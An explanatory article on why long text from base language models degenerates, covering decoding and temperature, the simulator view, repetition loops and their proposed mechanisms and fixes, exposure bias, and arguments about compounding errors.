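# Degeneration and Loss of Coherence in Long Text Generated by Base Language Models

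## What is a base model doing when it writes a long text, and what can go wrong?

A base language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to do only one thing, which is to predict what comes next in a document given its beginning. To generate text, a program picks a next word based on the model's predictions, adds it to the text, runs the model on the result, and repeats. Over a paragraph or two, the output often passes for something a person wrote, but over many pages it tends to go wrong. It may repeat one sentence over and over, decay into nonsense, drift to another subject, or turn partway through into a different document by a different author. Researchers use the word degeneration for text that becomes repetitive, bland or incoherent as it goes on.

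Most people have used base models only indirectly, through assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers make these assistants by training a base model further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, and on problems with checkable solutions. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use "base model" only for a model before this further training. A base model is trained only to match existing documents, so those documents are the obvious comparison for its output.

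### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token is usually about a word. German tokens tend to be shorter, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in the 12-word title of one of Einstein's papers. At each step the model takes in the text so far, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, which for current models is tens or hundreds of thousands of words, sometimes more. Text outside the window has no influence on the prediction.

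The textbook's running example is the context "So long and thanks for". To keep the arithmetic simple, the example allows only four next words, and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose the next word is "all". The model runs again on the longer context and now gives "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02.

The probability of a whole stretch of text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

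P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all the" a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and "all of" a probability of 0.44 × 0.02, or about 0.009.

Each additional token multiplies the text's probability by another number below one, so the probability of a full page is tiny and useless for comparing texts of different lengths. Researchers instead use log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the human author wrote "all the", the two losses are 0.82 and 0.26 (in natural logarithms) and the log loss is 0.54. Perplexity is e raised to the log loss. Here it is about 1.7, so on these two words the model did as well as if it had been choosing each time between 1.7 equally likely options. Lower is better on both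 measures.

Training adjusts the network to lower its log loss on human text. Jurafsky and Martin compare the procedure to a game Claude Shannon used to study English, in which a player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and, after each wrong guess, hears the right answer before moving on. In pretraining, likewise, the context for the next position contains what the human author wrote, whatever the model predicted. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. A model can therefore train on trillions of tokens without ever having to continue from its own mistake.

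### Writing by feeding the output back

When the model generates text, no author supplies the next token, so the model's own output is used instead. A decoding rule uses the model's probabilities to choose each token.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example it produces "all the" every time. Pure sampling draws a token at random according to the model's unaltered probabilities, so about 44 runs in 100 continue with "all" and about 8 in 100 with "that". The University of Washington's course slides, *Large Language Models*, give an exaggerated example of the difference. After "The city of Paris is", greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France" and pure sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Most pure samples are much more coherent than that, at least early on.

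Temperature allows settings between the two. The program divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02. At T = 0.1 "all" reaches 0.95, which is nearly the same as greedy decoding. Values above 1 make the probabilities more equal, and by T = 10 all four words are between 0.23 and 0.27.

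A text produced by repeatedly sampling a token and feeding it back into the model is called a rollout. It ends when the sampled token is the special token that marks the end of a document, or when the program reaches a length limit.

Nobody can compute log loss on a rollout, since there is no human text to score it against. What one can measure is how spread out the model's probabilities are at each step. This is the entropy: the negative log probability of each candidate token, averaged with the model's own probabilities as weights. In the example it is 1.21 at the first step and 0.71 at the second, because once "all" is in place the next word is easier to guess. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, set the two quantities side by side for each position t in a text:

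Entropy per step: Hₜ = average of −log P(token t | earlier tokens), over texts that the model wrote

Log loss: Lₜ = average of −log P(token t | earlier tokens), over texts that people wrote

The two averages differ only in who wrote the text. If the model's probabilities were right, the averages would be equal at every position, and a model for which they are equal is called entropy calibrated. Text tends to read as incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) describes the ideal as constant entropy, with the model as uncertain at its thousandth word as at its first. Cao and colleagues found that log loss on human text came close to that ideal, staying level or falling slightly with position, while the entropy of the models' own text rose.

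### The simulator view

*Simulators*, an essay published by the pseudonymous writer janus in September 2022, compares a base model to a law of physics. As the blog Astral Codex Ten sums up janus's argument, GPT is not an agent that pursues goals, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions, which people worried about advanced AI had spent the previous decade debating. The text so far is the state of a small world, and the model is a rule for how that world changes with each token. Repeated sampling produces a history that follows the rule. Narrators and characters exist in that world as planets exist in ours, and the same rule can produce a saint, a swindler or a shipping forecast depending on how the text begins. The simulation is the text as it unfolds, and the network doesn't need to contain a working model of the author's brain to produce it.

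*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) defines the simulator slightly more broadly, as the base model together with the sampling procedure. This definition is more useful for long texts because a new decoding rule can completely change the rollouts while the network stays the same.

In the essay, janus also argued that as training brings a model closer to optimal prediction, its rollouts become statistically harder to distinguish from the training documents. The reasoning is that log loss is lowest, on average, for the model whose probabilities equal the true frequencies. If every next-token probability is right, then by the product formula the probability of every complete text is right too, so pure sampling produces each possible document exactly as often as the process behind the training data does.

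The argument depends on pure sampling. Under greedy decoding, even a perfect model would imitate human writing poorly, because it would always continue a given opening in the same way, while human authors vary. The argument also describes a limit, and some documents make that limit practically impossible to reach exactly. For example, some web pages print a cryptographic hash (a scrambled fingerprint of a phrase, practically impossible to reverse) followed by the phrase itself. The page's author had the phrase first, but a model working from left to right sees the hash first and would have to reverse it to predict the phrase. Such pages are a tiny share of the web, so they matter little to the argument in practice. The serious question is how fast generated text improves as prediction improves. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) argues that perplexity, which captures only the average error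 per step, can look good while errors accumulate in generated text.

Simulation fidelity is how closely a model's rollouts match, statistically, the human-written documents it learned from. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* provides a convenient way to make this precise. Let f be any function that turns a text into a number, such as the share of sentences that occur more than once. If the average of f over human texts differs from its average over rollouts of the same length, the model has lost fidelity with respect to f. Perfect fidelity would mean no difference for any f. Researchers can check only a few such functions, and a model can do well on sentence length but very badly on plot.

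### Four ways a rollout fails

Suppose a story opens like this (the opening and its continuations are invented): "The ferry was late. Bridget sat on her suitcase and counted the gulls on the harbour wall."

In a repetition loop, a span of text comes back word for word or nearly so, often until the program hits its length limit:

> She counted them again. There were eleven gulls on the wall.
> She counted them again. There were eleven gulls on the wall.

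Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes this as a common failure of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020.

Incoherence is the loss of sense. Grammar can survive for a while after meaning has gone:

> Eleven of them, which the timetable had borrowed under its own elbow,
> and so the harbour was Thursday to whoever folds a gull in litres.

Topic drift is harder to catch, because every sentence follows decently from the one before it and only the distance from the opening gives it away:

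> Gulls can live for thirty years, and many return to the same nest.
> A nest box should face north-east, with an entrance hole of 32 millimetres.

A switch is a sudden change of narrator or of document. Here the first line changes the narrator and the second changes the document:

> By four o'clock my back hurt, so I went in and asked the clerk.
> Posted in Fiction. 3 comments. Next post: our winter opening hours.

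Base models learn from web pages, which include menus, bylines and comment sections, so the second line resembles text they were trained on. The opening also doesn't establish who is writing or why, which makes a switch easier. When the change is gradual, with one speaker slowly taking on other traits or another voice, it is called character drift.

### When a change counts as a failure

People also write text that repeats itself, changes subject, or is hard to follow. Songs have choruses, a lease may repeat "the Tenant shall" forty times, and server logs are almost entirely repetition. Forum threads change speaker every few lines and subject every few pages, and a story on a blog is often followed by a comment section. Some novels, such as *Finnegans Wake*, can seem incoherent, and they are presumably in the training data.

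A loop or digression in one rollout is weak evidence of failure unless it runs on for many pages. Better evidence comes from comparing how often these patterns appear in rollouts and in human text. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 human short stories contain the same sentence three times in a row, and that 120 in every 1,000 rollouts do when they start from the openings of those same stories. Any one of the 120 might be a good story with a refrain, but the model is still failing because it repeats sentences far more often than human writers do. A model can also repeat too little. One that never wrote a chorus would not match human songwriting, even if no reader complained, and a decoding rule that forbids all repetition would have this effect.

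The human text used for comparison has to be of the same kind as the machine text, since the normal amount of wandering in a forum thread would be alarming in a patent, and it has to go through the same test. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) is a good example of how to do this with human judges. Crowd workers marked faults such as "off-prompt" (unrelated to the opening, or at odds with it) and "self-contradiction" in both human-written and machine-written paragraphs, about 41,000 spans across 1,300 paragraphs. A count of contradictions in machine text means very little without the human rate, because human authors also contradict themselves and readers sometimes see contradictions that aren't there.

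Not all training data is written by humans. Astral Codex Ten points out that GPT-3 learned from web text that included discussions of its predecessor GPT-2, with samples of GPT-2 repeating itself. For a model trained on such pages, a passage that loops is to some small extent an accurate imitation. A rollout can therefore match the training data slightly better by resembling human writing slightly less. Where training data and human writing differ, human writing is the standard for simulation fidelity.

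## Why do models fall into repetition loops?

Machine-written loops on the web can't be the main cause, because models trained only on human writing fall into loops too. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter base model on Wikitext-103 alone, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. Only about 0.02% of the sentences in the collection repeat the sentence before them. The researchers then gave the model 50-token openings from articles outside its training set and let it continue by greedy decoding. After an opening about a crater on the Moon, the model wrote a plausible sentence about the crater's age, then repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over.

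In greedy continuations of 100 tokens, 14.5% of the sentences duplicated another sentence in the same continuation, compared with 0.01% in the human originals.

### How one repeat becomes a loop

After the sentence about the highlands, the model has to start another. "The" is a likely first word almost anywhere in Wikipedia, and "South" is a likely second word in an article about the South Crater, so the model can start repeating the earlier sentence more or less by accident. Because "is located" followed "The South Crater" the last time, "is" becomes more probable, then "located", and so on to the full stop. Once the context contains two copies of the sentence, a third is more likely than the second was. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement.

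To measure it, they forced the repeats instead of waiting for the model to produce them. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikitext-103, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, pasted each one 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability that the model gave to every token in every copy. They then computed three numbers for each copy:

- Average token probability: the mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in that copy.
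- Rate of increase: the share of tokens that had a higher probability in that copy than in the original sentence.
- Winner rate: the share of tokens that had gained probability and were also the most probable next token, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

In an invented example, the sentence "I love oranges." is four tokens, counting the full stop. Their probabilities are 0.05, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.60 in the original and 0.08, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 in the next copy. The average token probability rises from 0.19 to 0.56. The rate of increase is 100% because all four tokens became more likely. If some other word is still more likely than "I" to open a sentence, the winner rate is 75%.

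In the experiment, the rate of increase was above 90% after a single earlier copy for all three kinds of text, even random strings, so the effect doesn't depend on the sentence making sense. All three measures then rose almost steadily with each further copy until they levelled off, and they rose faster for real sentences than for random strings. When the researchers split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by original probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding builds sentences from high-probability tokens, so it produces the sentences most prone to looping.

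The height of the ceiling matters a great deal if the program samples. The crater sentence has 14 tokens, counting the full stop. If each had a probability of 0.9, pure sampling would reproduce the whole sentence about 23 times in 100, and the loop would soon break. At 0.99, it would reproduce the sentence 87 times in 100, and the model would write six or seven more copies on average before the loop broke. Greedy decoding would stay in the loop in either case, because it always picks the most probable token, which is the repeating one. A loop is called locked when the decoding rule allows only the repeating token at each step.

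The 90% figure counts a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and a rise isn't a fault in itself. A person reading a song who reaches "I love" for the second time would also expect "oranges". Even near-certainty after fifty copies of a line may be the right prediction, since a human document with that many copies is probably a log or a template and will probably go on repeating. The clearest mismatch with human writing is at the start of the loop, because human authors hardly ever begin one, while greedy decoding does so whenever the repeating token is even slightly more probable than any other. Under top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, 1.4% of the same Wikipedia model's four-word sequences were duplicates, close to the 1.1% in human text and far below the 44.2% under greedy decoding.

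Xu and colleagues also tried to train the tendency away. Their method, DITTO, builds artificial training passages by repeating one sentence until the passage is full, and adds this penalty for each token in each copy:

penalty = −log(1 − |P(token in copy n) − λ × P(same token in copy n−1)|)

The penalty is smallest when a token's probability in each copy of a sentence is λ times its probability in the copy before. With λ at 0.5, a token with probability 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next. After 10,000 training steps, half on this penalty and half on ordinary text, the share of duplicate four-word sequences under greedy decoding fell from 44.2% to 22.0%, and the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%. Perplexity on human text improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3. A variant only required each copy to be at most λ times as probable as the one before. With it, the model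 learned to give a repeated sentence almost no probability after one copy, which would also rule out choruses, and its text was less like human text overall.

DITTO helps, but 22% is still twenty times the human rate. Xu and colleagues also say they haven't explained why a network raises the probability of repeated tokens.

### Copying circuits

Models fall into repetition loops partly because of attention, the operation by which they use earlier text. At each position, dozens or hundreds of attention heads each assign weights to the earlier positions and carry information forward from those with high weight. Some of these, called induction heads, copy earlier text. Suppose the current token is "South" and "South Crater" has appeared before. A head in an early layer has already marked each position with the token before it, so the earlier "Crater" is marked as coming after "South". The induction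 head looks for positions whose mark matches the current token, attends to "Crater", and raises the probability that "Crater" comes next.

An induction head relies on information written by a head in an earlier layer, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Induction heads form very early in pretraining in models of every size above that minimum. A model needs something like them to reuse a surname from the previous paragraph or to follow a pattern set by examples in its prompt.

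An induction head can copy a sequence that has appeared only once, which fits the jump that Xu and colleagues saw after a single copy. Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, seven copies of a phrase from *Richard III* and looked at the induction heads in one layer. One head attended mostly to the latest copy, while another attended about equally to all of them. The second kind of head would have more matching positions to draw on with each copy. This could help explain self-reinforcement, but the experiment didn't test it.

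Once a loop is running, the way that many current models represent position helps to keep it stable. With rotary position embeddings, the score that decides how much the token at position t attends to the token at position i depends on what the two tokens are and on the distance t − i, and the absolute positions drop out. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, point out what this means for a loop that repeats every P tokens. The token at t is nearly the same as the token at t − P, the token at i is nearly the same as the token at i − P, and the distance hasn't changed. So

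score(t, i) ≈ score(t − P, i − P)

and the heads produce nearly the same output as they did one cycle ago, which leads to nearly the same next token. This holds once the heads have locked onto a short recent stretch of text, so it explains why loops last better than it explains why they start.

The same group built prompts to provoke loops, such as a request for strictly formatted data from long, noisy news articles. Under greedy decoding with a limit of 2,500 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B looped in 94% to 100% of runs. Going by their developers' naming conventions, Qwen3-1.7B is a tuned model and Llama3.2-1B is a base model. The group's remedy, LoopGuard, edits the cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that they needn't be recomputed. When a loop starts, LoopGuard deletes the repeating tail from the cache and keeps the start of the prompt, a thin sample of the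 middle and some of the recent text. This reduced loop rates to between 1.3% and 2.7%.

The cache itself probably doesn't sustain loops, since a full cache gives the same predictions as computing everything afresh. Xu, Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe its reuse as part of what sustains them. Deleting cache entries removes the repeated copies from the context available to the model, and the loop stops. This is good causal evidence for self-reinforcement, in which the copies in the context keep the loop going. Timing also mattered, as a version that pruned the cache constantly still looped in 80% of runs.

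### Repetition in the training data

A network learns to copy because copying lowers its loss on human text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that this is the basic cause of loops and that several other explanations reduce to it.

They first tested for a correlation between repetition in training data and in output. They scored every training passage by the share of its word pairs that duplicate an earlier pair, sorted each of five datasets by this score, cut each into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model (OpenAI's 2019 base model design) on each part. Under greedy decoding, the models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition, and their output contained over ten times as much as their training data. But passages full of repeated pairs probably differ from other passages in other ways too, so the correlation alone doesn't prove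 much.

The main experiment is better. It uses repetition dropout, which finds word sequences that occur more than once in a training passage and hides each from the attention heads with a probability of 0.6. The model still has to predict the repeated words, but often can't see the other copies. Nothing is hidden after training. As a control, the researchers hid the same number of tokens at random. The table gives the percentage of duplicate word pairs in the models' greedy continuations.

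| | Wikitext-103 | FreeLaw (court opinions) | OpenWebText2 (web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1 | 51.7 | 74.0 |
| Random dropout | 38.3 | 38.8 | 63.4 |
| Repetition dropout | 9.8 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| Human text | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Hiding repeated text from models during training removed most of the looping, while hiding random text removed much less, so models loop largely because of what they learn from repeats. Hiding repeats also made the models worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity on Wikitext-103 from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 for hiding random text.

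In an analysis of 300 repeated word pairs, about half were grammatical, such as a preposition with an article. Roughly another quarter were stock expressions like "pair of", and the rest belonged to the subject of the passage. When Li and colleagues masked the earlier occurrence, only the subject words became noticeably harder to predict, which suggests that they account for most of the harm from masking repetition. For example, an article on military uniforms repeats "generals", and a model that can't look back for the word predicts it badly.

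This account is compatible with the one about induction heads. The network learns to copy because its training data contains repetition, and induction heads are a large part of how it copies. Repetition dropout interferes with both at once, so its effects don't show which matters more.

Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that rival remedies work because they penalise repetition in the training data. One of these remedies, ScaleGrad, pushes a model towards words that are new to the passage. It cut the share of duplicate word pairs on Wikitext-103 from 47.1% to 12.5%. Applying it only to repeated words, which make up 19% of the text, cut the share to 17.5%, and applying it to a random 19% of words cut it to 23.0%. Random selection gave most of the same benefit, so the advantage of targeting repeats is too small to support the claim.

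DITTO also helped much less in their test, cutting duplicate four-word sequences only from 32.6% to 28.3%, whereas Xu and colleagues, who invented it, had halved them. The two groups used different model designs and prompt lengths, and neither set of results shows which difference explains the gap.

Li and colleagues also tested OPT, another family of base models, made by Meta. Repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a lot. They then tuned Llama 2 on different sets of instructions and answers. The untuned version produced 47.8% duplicate pairs. Tuning on Alpaca, which contains little repetition, lowered the rate to 15.1%. Tuning on a more repetitive set that they had made from Wikitext-103 raised it to 54.1%, and a mixture of the two gave 41.6%. Whether instruction tuning reduced repetition therefore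 depended on the content of the tuning data.

### Words that every path leads to

An older explanation doesn't involve copying. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020), Fu, Lam and colleagues approximate a language model by a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. The model's probabilities form a table called the transition matrix, with a row for every current word and a column for every next word. The chance of looping back can be computed from this table. When the matrix is raised to the power k, each entry on its diagonal gives the probability that a text now at a certain word will be at the same word k steps later.

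In this account, repetition loops come from high-inflow words, which many other words lead to with high probability. "The" is a likely example. A text keeps coming back to such a word, and each time it can repeat what followed last time. The remedy is to merge a high-inflow word with the word before it, so that "of the" becomes one item in the vocabulary and fewer paths lead to "the".

Under greedy decoding, a Markov model predicts more looping than real models show. As soon as any word occurs a second time, the model repeats the choices it made after the first occurrence, so the text must loop forever. Real models condition on the whole context and often get past a second "the" without looping. A Markov model also can't produce self-reinforcement, because the probability of "Crater" after "South" is the same in the hundredth copy as in the first. Xu and colleagues raise this objection, and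 their measurements support it.

Li and colleagues tested the remedy by merging all high-inflow pairs, which covered 31% of the words in Wikitext-103. This lowered duplicate pairs from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeated within a passage covered 8% of the words and lowered the rate nearly as much, to 43.6%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised it to 52.4%. High inflow may help explain how a text happens to return to an earlier phrase, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't explain why the text keeps repeating that phrase.

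### Repetition as a fallback

A model might also repeat itself as a fallback when it is uncertain, for instance when asked for a fact it hasn't learned. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) attributes this explanation to Ivgi and colleagues (2024). On this view, small models fall back on repetition, while larger, better-trained models invent facts.

Some evidence from tuned models suggests that models loop where their knowledge runs out. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for every number from 48 to 88. Across four model sizes, requests for the US states and the chemical elements produced no loops in 128 runs, while reworded requests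 for constellations, Pokémon and television episodes produced 46 in 256. This comparison covers only a few prompts, though, and the lists differ in other ways too.

Mahaut and Franzon looked for the same thing inside base models and found a less simple picture. They used Pythia, a family of openly available base models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They cut 16,000 human sentences off after 50 characters and had the 1.4-billion-parameter model continue each by greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens. About 82% of the continuations ended in a loop, typically with a cycle of around 25 tokens. For each of these, they made a second prompt containing only the looping phrase written twice. Both prompts lead to the same loop, but the first is ordinary prose and the second is an explicit pattern to copy.

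The outputs matched, but their probabilities differed. After ordinary prose, the looping tokens had high probability and low entropy from the first cycles. After the bare pattern, their probability started low and rose sharply at about the second cycle. In both cases it ended up near certainty. If loops were simply a response to uncertainty, the loops after prose would be expected to start out uncertain, and they didn't. But the design favours this result. Greedy decoding had picked those phrases because each token was the most probable one after that particular opening, so their high probabilities are partly built in. The measurements are also more informative about the loop than about the moment just before it, when uncertainty would have its effect.

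The attention heads also behaved differently in the two conditions. Two heads favoured the looping token in both, but after ordinary prose they reached full strength only in the second cycle, when the context already held two copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts some other way and then triggers the copying mechanism. After prose, most heads contributed a little to the loop and hardly any opposed it. After the bare pattern, a few heads provided most of the support for the loop, and a growing number favoured tokens that would have ended it. The two conditions looked much more alike in the smallest model. These results are based on what each head's output would predict by itself. Nobody switched the heads off to see whether the loop would stop, so their roles remain uncertain.

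The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling. Loops that continued several copies in the prompt usually came out the same as under greedy decoding, even when top-p allowed a wide range of tokens. Loops that followed prose were more likely to change wording or end. A remedy for one kind may therefore do little for the other, and results from prompts such as "Jack Jack Jack" may not apply to a story that has started to repeat itself.

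### Turning repetition up and down inside the network

Other researchers have tried to find and change the parts of a network that produce repetition. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are the names of base versions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, and people can often recognise what a feature stands for. The researchers turned up one feature at a time, had the model answer questions, and labelled the feature a repetition feature if the answers scored at least 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale of word repetition.

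Turning up all these features in one layer of GPT-2 small raised the repetition score on requests for lists from 0.37 to 0.72, while turning up an equal number of other features left it at 0.37. The rise is weak evidence because the researchers had chosen the features for having this effect. Turning them off is a fairer test, and it lowered the score to 0.19. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.18. Turning the features off changed almost nothing on everyday factual questions, where the models already repeated themselves less.

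The features that appeared in more than one of the question sets related to names, times and mathematics. A feature for repetition in general would presumably not be tied to particular subjects, so Yao and colleagues may instead have found features for the content that models repeat most often.

Mahaut and Franzon describe earlier work by Hiraoka and Inui, who found individual neurons whose activity rises with each cycle of a loop. Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed neurons in the tuned Gemma 4 models. In the smallest model, their list prompts produced 13 loops in 128 runs. Setting the three most strongly suspected neurons in one layer to zero reduced this to 4, and reversing the sign of a single neuron's output reduced it to 0.

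However, the researchers had picked the neuron using those same 128 runs. On 96 new runs with reworded prompts and different random seeds, the edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4. It stopped five loops and caused three new ones, a difference well within chance. The number of answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81. A second version that also strengthened another neuron reduced loops to 1 in 96 runs, but the model then left more items out of its lists.

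Larger models needed larger edits. In the 31-billion-parameter version, editing 1,062 neurons reduced loops on new runs from 13 in 96 to 3 in 96. Lazaridis and colleagues compared each edit with random edits of the same size, and the chosen neurons clearly did better in only some settings. The method for ranking suspicious neurons was also unstable. Across different loops from the same prompt, its lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 20% in the largest model and 10% in the second smallest.

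## What is exposure bias, and must small errors compound?

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on human-written context and having it generate from its own output. Teacher forcing doesn't train a model to continue from its own mistakes. A repetition loop reinforces itself through the model's output, and other mistakes might grow in the same way.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the problem for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. When such a network captions a photograph, one of the tasks they studied, a wrong word early in the caption becomes input for the next prediction. This can put the network in a state it never reached in training, where the next word is more likely to be wrong too. Ranzato, Chopra and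 colleagues (2015) later named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

The idea of exposure bias alone doesn't determine how quickly errors should grow. Researchers who trained programs to drive and play video games had already studied that question.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's decisions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, records what the expert saw and did, then trains the program to predict the action from what the expert saw. A program trained on a careful driver's recordings has no example of how to steer back if it drifts towards the kerb, because the careful driver never drifted there. Pretraining a language model is behaviour cloning in which human authors are the experts, the text so far is what they saw, and the next token is what they did.

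Let e be the share of steps at which the learner chooses differently from the expert, measured in situations that the expert got into. Let T be the number of steps, and let each bad step cost 1. If a mistake has no effect on later steps, the expected cost is eT. In the worst case, one mistake leads into unfamiliar territory and every later step goes wrong as well. The chance of ever making a first mistake is at most eT, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step. A first mistake can spoil at most T steps. So the expected cost is at most

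eT × T = eT²

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the cost can grow quadratically in this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) adds that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

For a text of 1,000 tokens and an error rate of 0.001, eT is 1 and eT² is 1,000. The bounds therefore allow anything from a single slip to a completely ruined text, and one needs further assumptions to get a useful number. If mistakes come at a steady rate and each one ruins everything after it, the expected number of bad tokens is 368. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

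T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / 4e + 1/2

which here comes to 284. A string of 0s and 1s in which every symbol should match the one before produces exactly this count. A model that copies the previous symbol correctly 999 times in 1,000 still gets 28% of the string wrong, because after one slip every symbol is wrong until another slip flips it back.

Errors compound much less if mistakes are easy to recover from. Ross and colleagues suppose that the expert takes over right after a mistake, and let u be the most bad tokens that the mistake can then lead to. The expected total is then at most uTe. If u is 5, that is at most 5 bad tokens in the 1,000-token text. But e must now be the error rate in situations that the learner itself gets into, which pretraining doesn't measure.

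Whether text is recoverable depends on the mistake and on what counts as a cost. An odd adjective in a story usually adds no further cost, since a human author who took over could carry on normally. With a loop, the expert would probably keep repeating too, because the expert here is human writing in general, and human text that already contains fifty copies of a line probably continues with more. Having the expert take over wouldn't end the loop, so if the cost is the amount of repeated text, u is close to T. If the cost is disagreement with the expert at each step, the loop adds almost no cost once it is running, because the expert would continue it too.

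### Measuring the excess

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora and colleagues tried to find out where between eT and eT² a real language model falls. They compare the model with an oracle, an ideal predictor that gives the right probability for every next token. The error at one step is

log (oracle's probability of the token / model's probability of the token)

averaged over the tokens that the oracle would write next. They add up these errors along texts that the model wrote, and then do the same along human texts. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which the first total exceeds the second. If it is zero, the model does as well on its own text as on human text.

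The team tested the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on 20,000 openings from Wikitext-103, with a maximum length of 512 tokens. Since no oracle for human writing exists, they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikitext-103 as a substitute. The team describes the growth of accumulated error with length as near-quadratic. Errors did compound, but at this length the total stayed much closer to the floor than to the eT² ceiling. It exceeded the floor by 61% under greedy decoding and 39% under pure sampling, whereas a model at the ceiling would exceed it by about 50,000%.

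This design has two weaknesses. The stand-in oracle, like GPT-2, learned only from human text, so its probabilities may be no better than GPT-2's on text that GPT-2 has already degraded. A step-by-step comparison with an oracle can also miss loops, for the reason just given. The eT² ceiling is only a rough guide here, since its proof assumes that the loss at each step is at most 1, and a log ratio has no upper limit.

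*DistillLens* (2026) applies the same measure to distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one. The larger model is the target and gives a probability after any context, so no stand-in for it is necessary.

### Does correctness decay exponentially?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularised a starker argument in 2023. Picture all the correct answers to a question as the branches of a tree. If each new token has a probability e of leaving the tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

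(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, the probability of a correct output is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. More training can reduce e, but by this argument the probability still decays exponentially with length for any model that feeds its own output back in. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun still held this view in September 2025.

The formula can hold even if errors are not independent, although the usual objection is that it assumes they are. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The chance that a whole answer is correct is the product, over all its tokens, of the chance that each token is correct given that all earlier ones were. If each of those chances is 1 − e, the formula follows. The argument does assume that e stays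 the same as a correct answer gets longer, and that an answer can't return to the tree of correct answers after leaving it.

Models sometimes recover from their errors. A commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model working through a problem in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra and suggests testing whether a formula that allows for recovery fits real systems better.

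Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the other assumption, a constant e. They argue that a few decisive tokens, such as factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic, carry most of the risk. The rest follow from grammar and from what the text has already established. With k decisive tokens, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

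where e_key is the error rate on decisive tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. The 2024 work that they rely on found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context.

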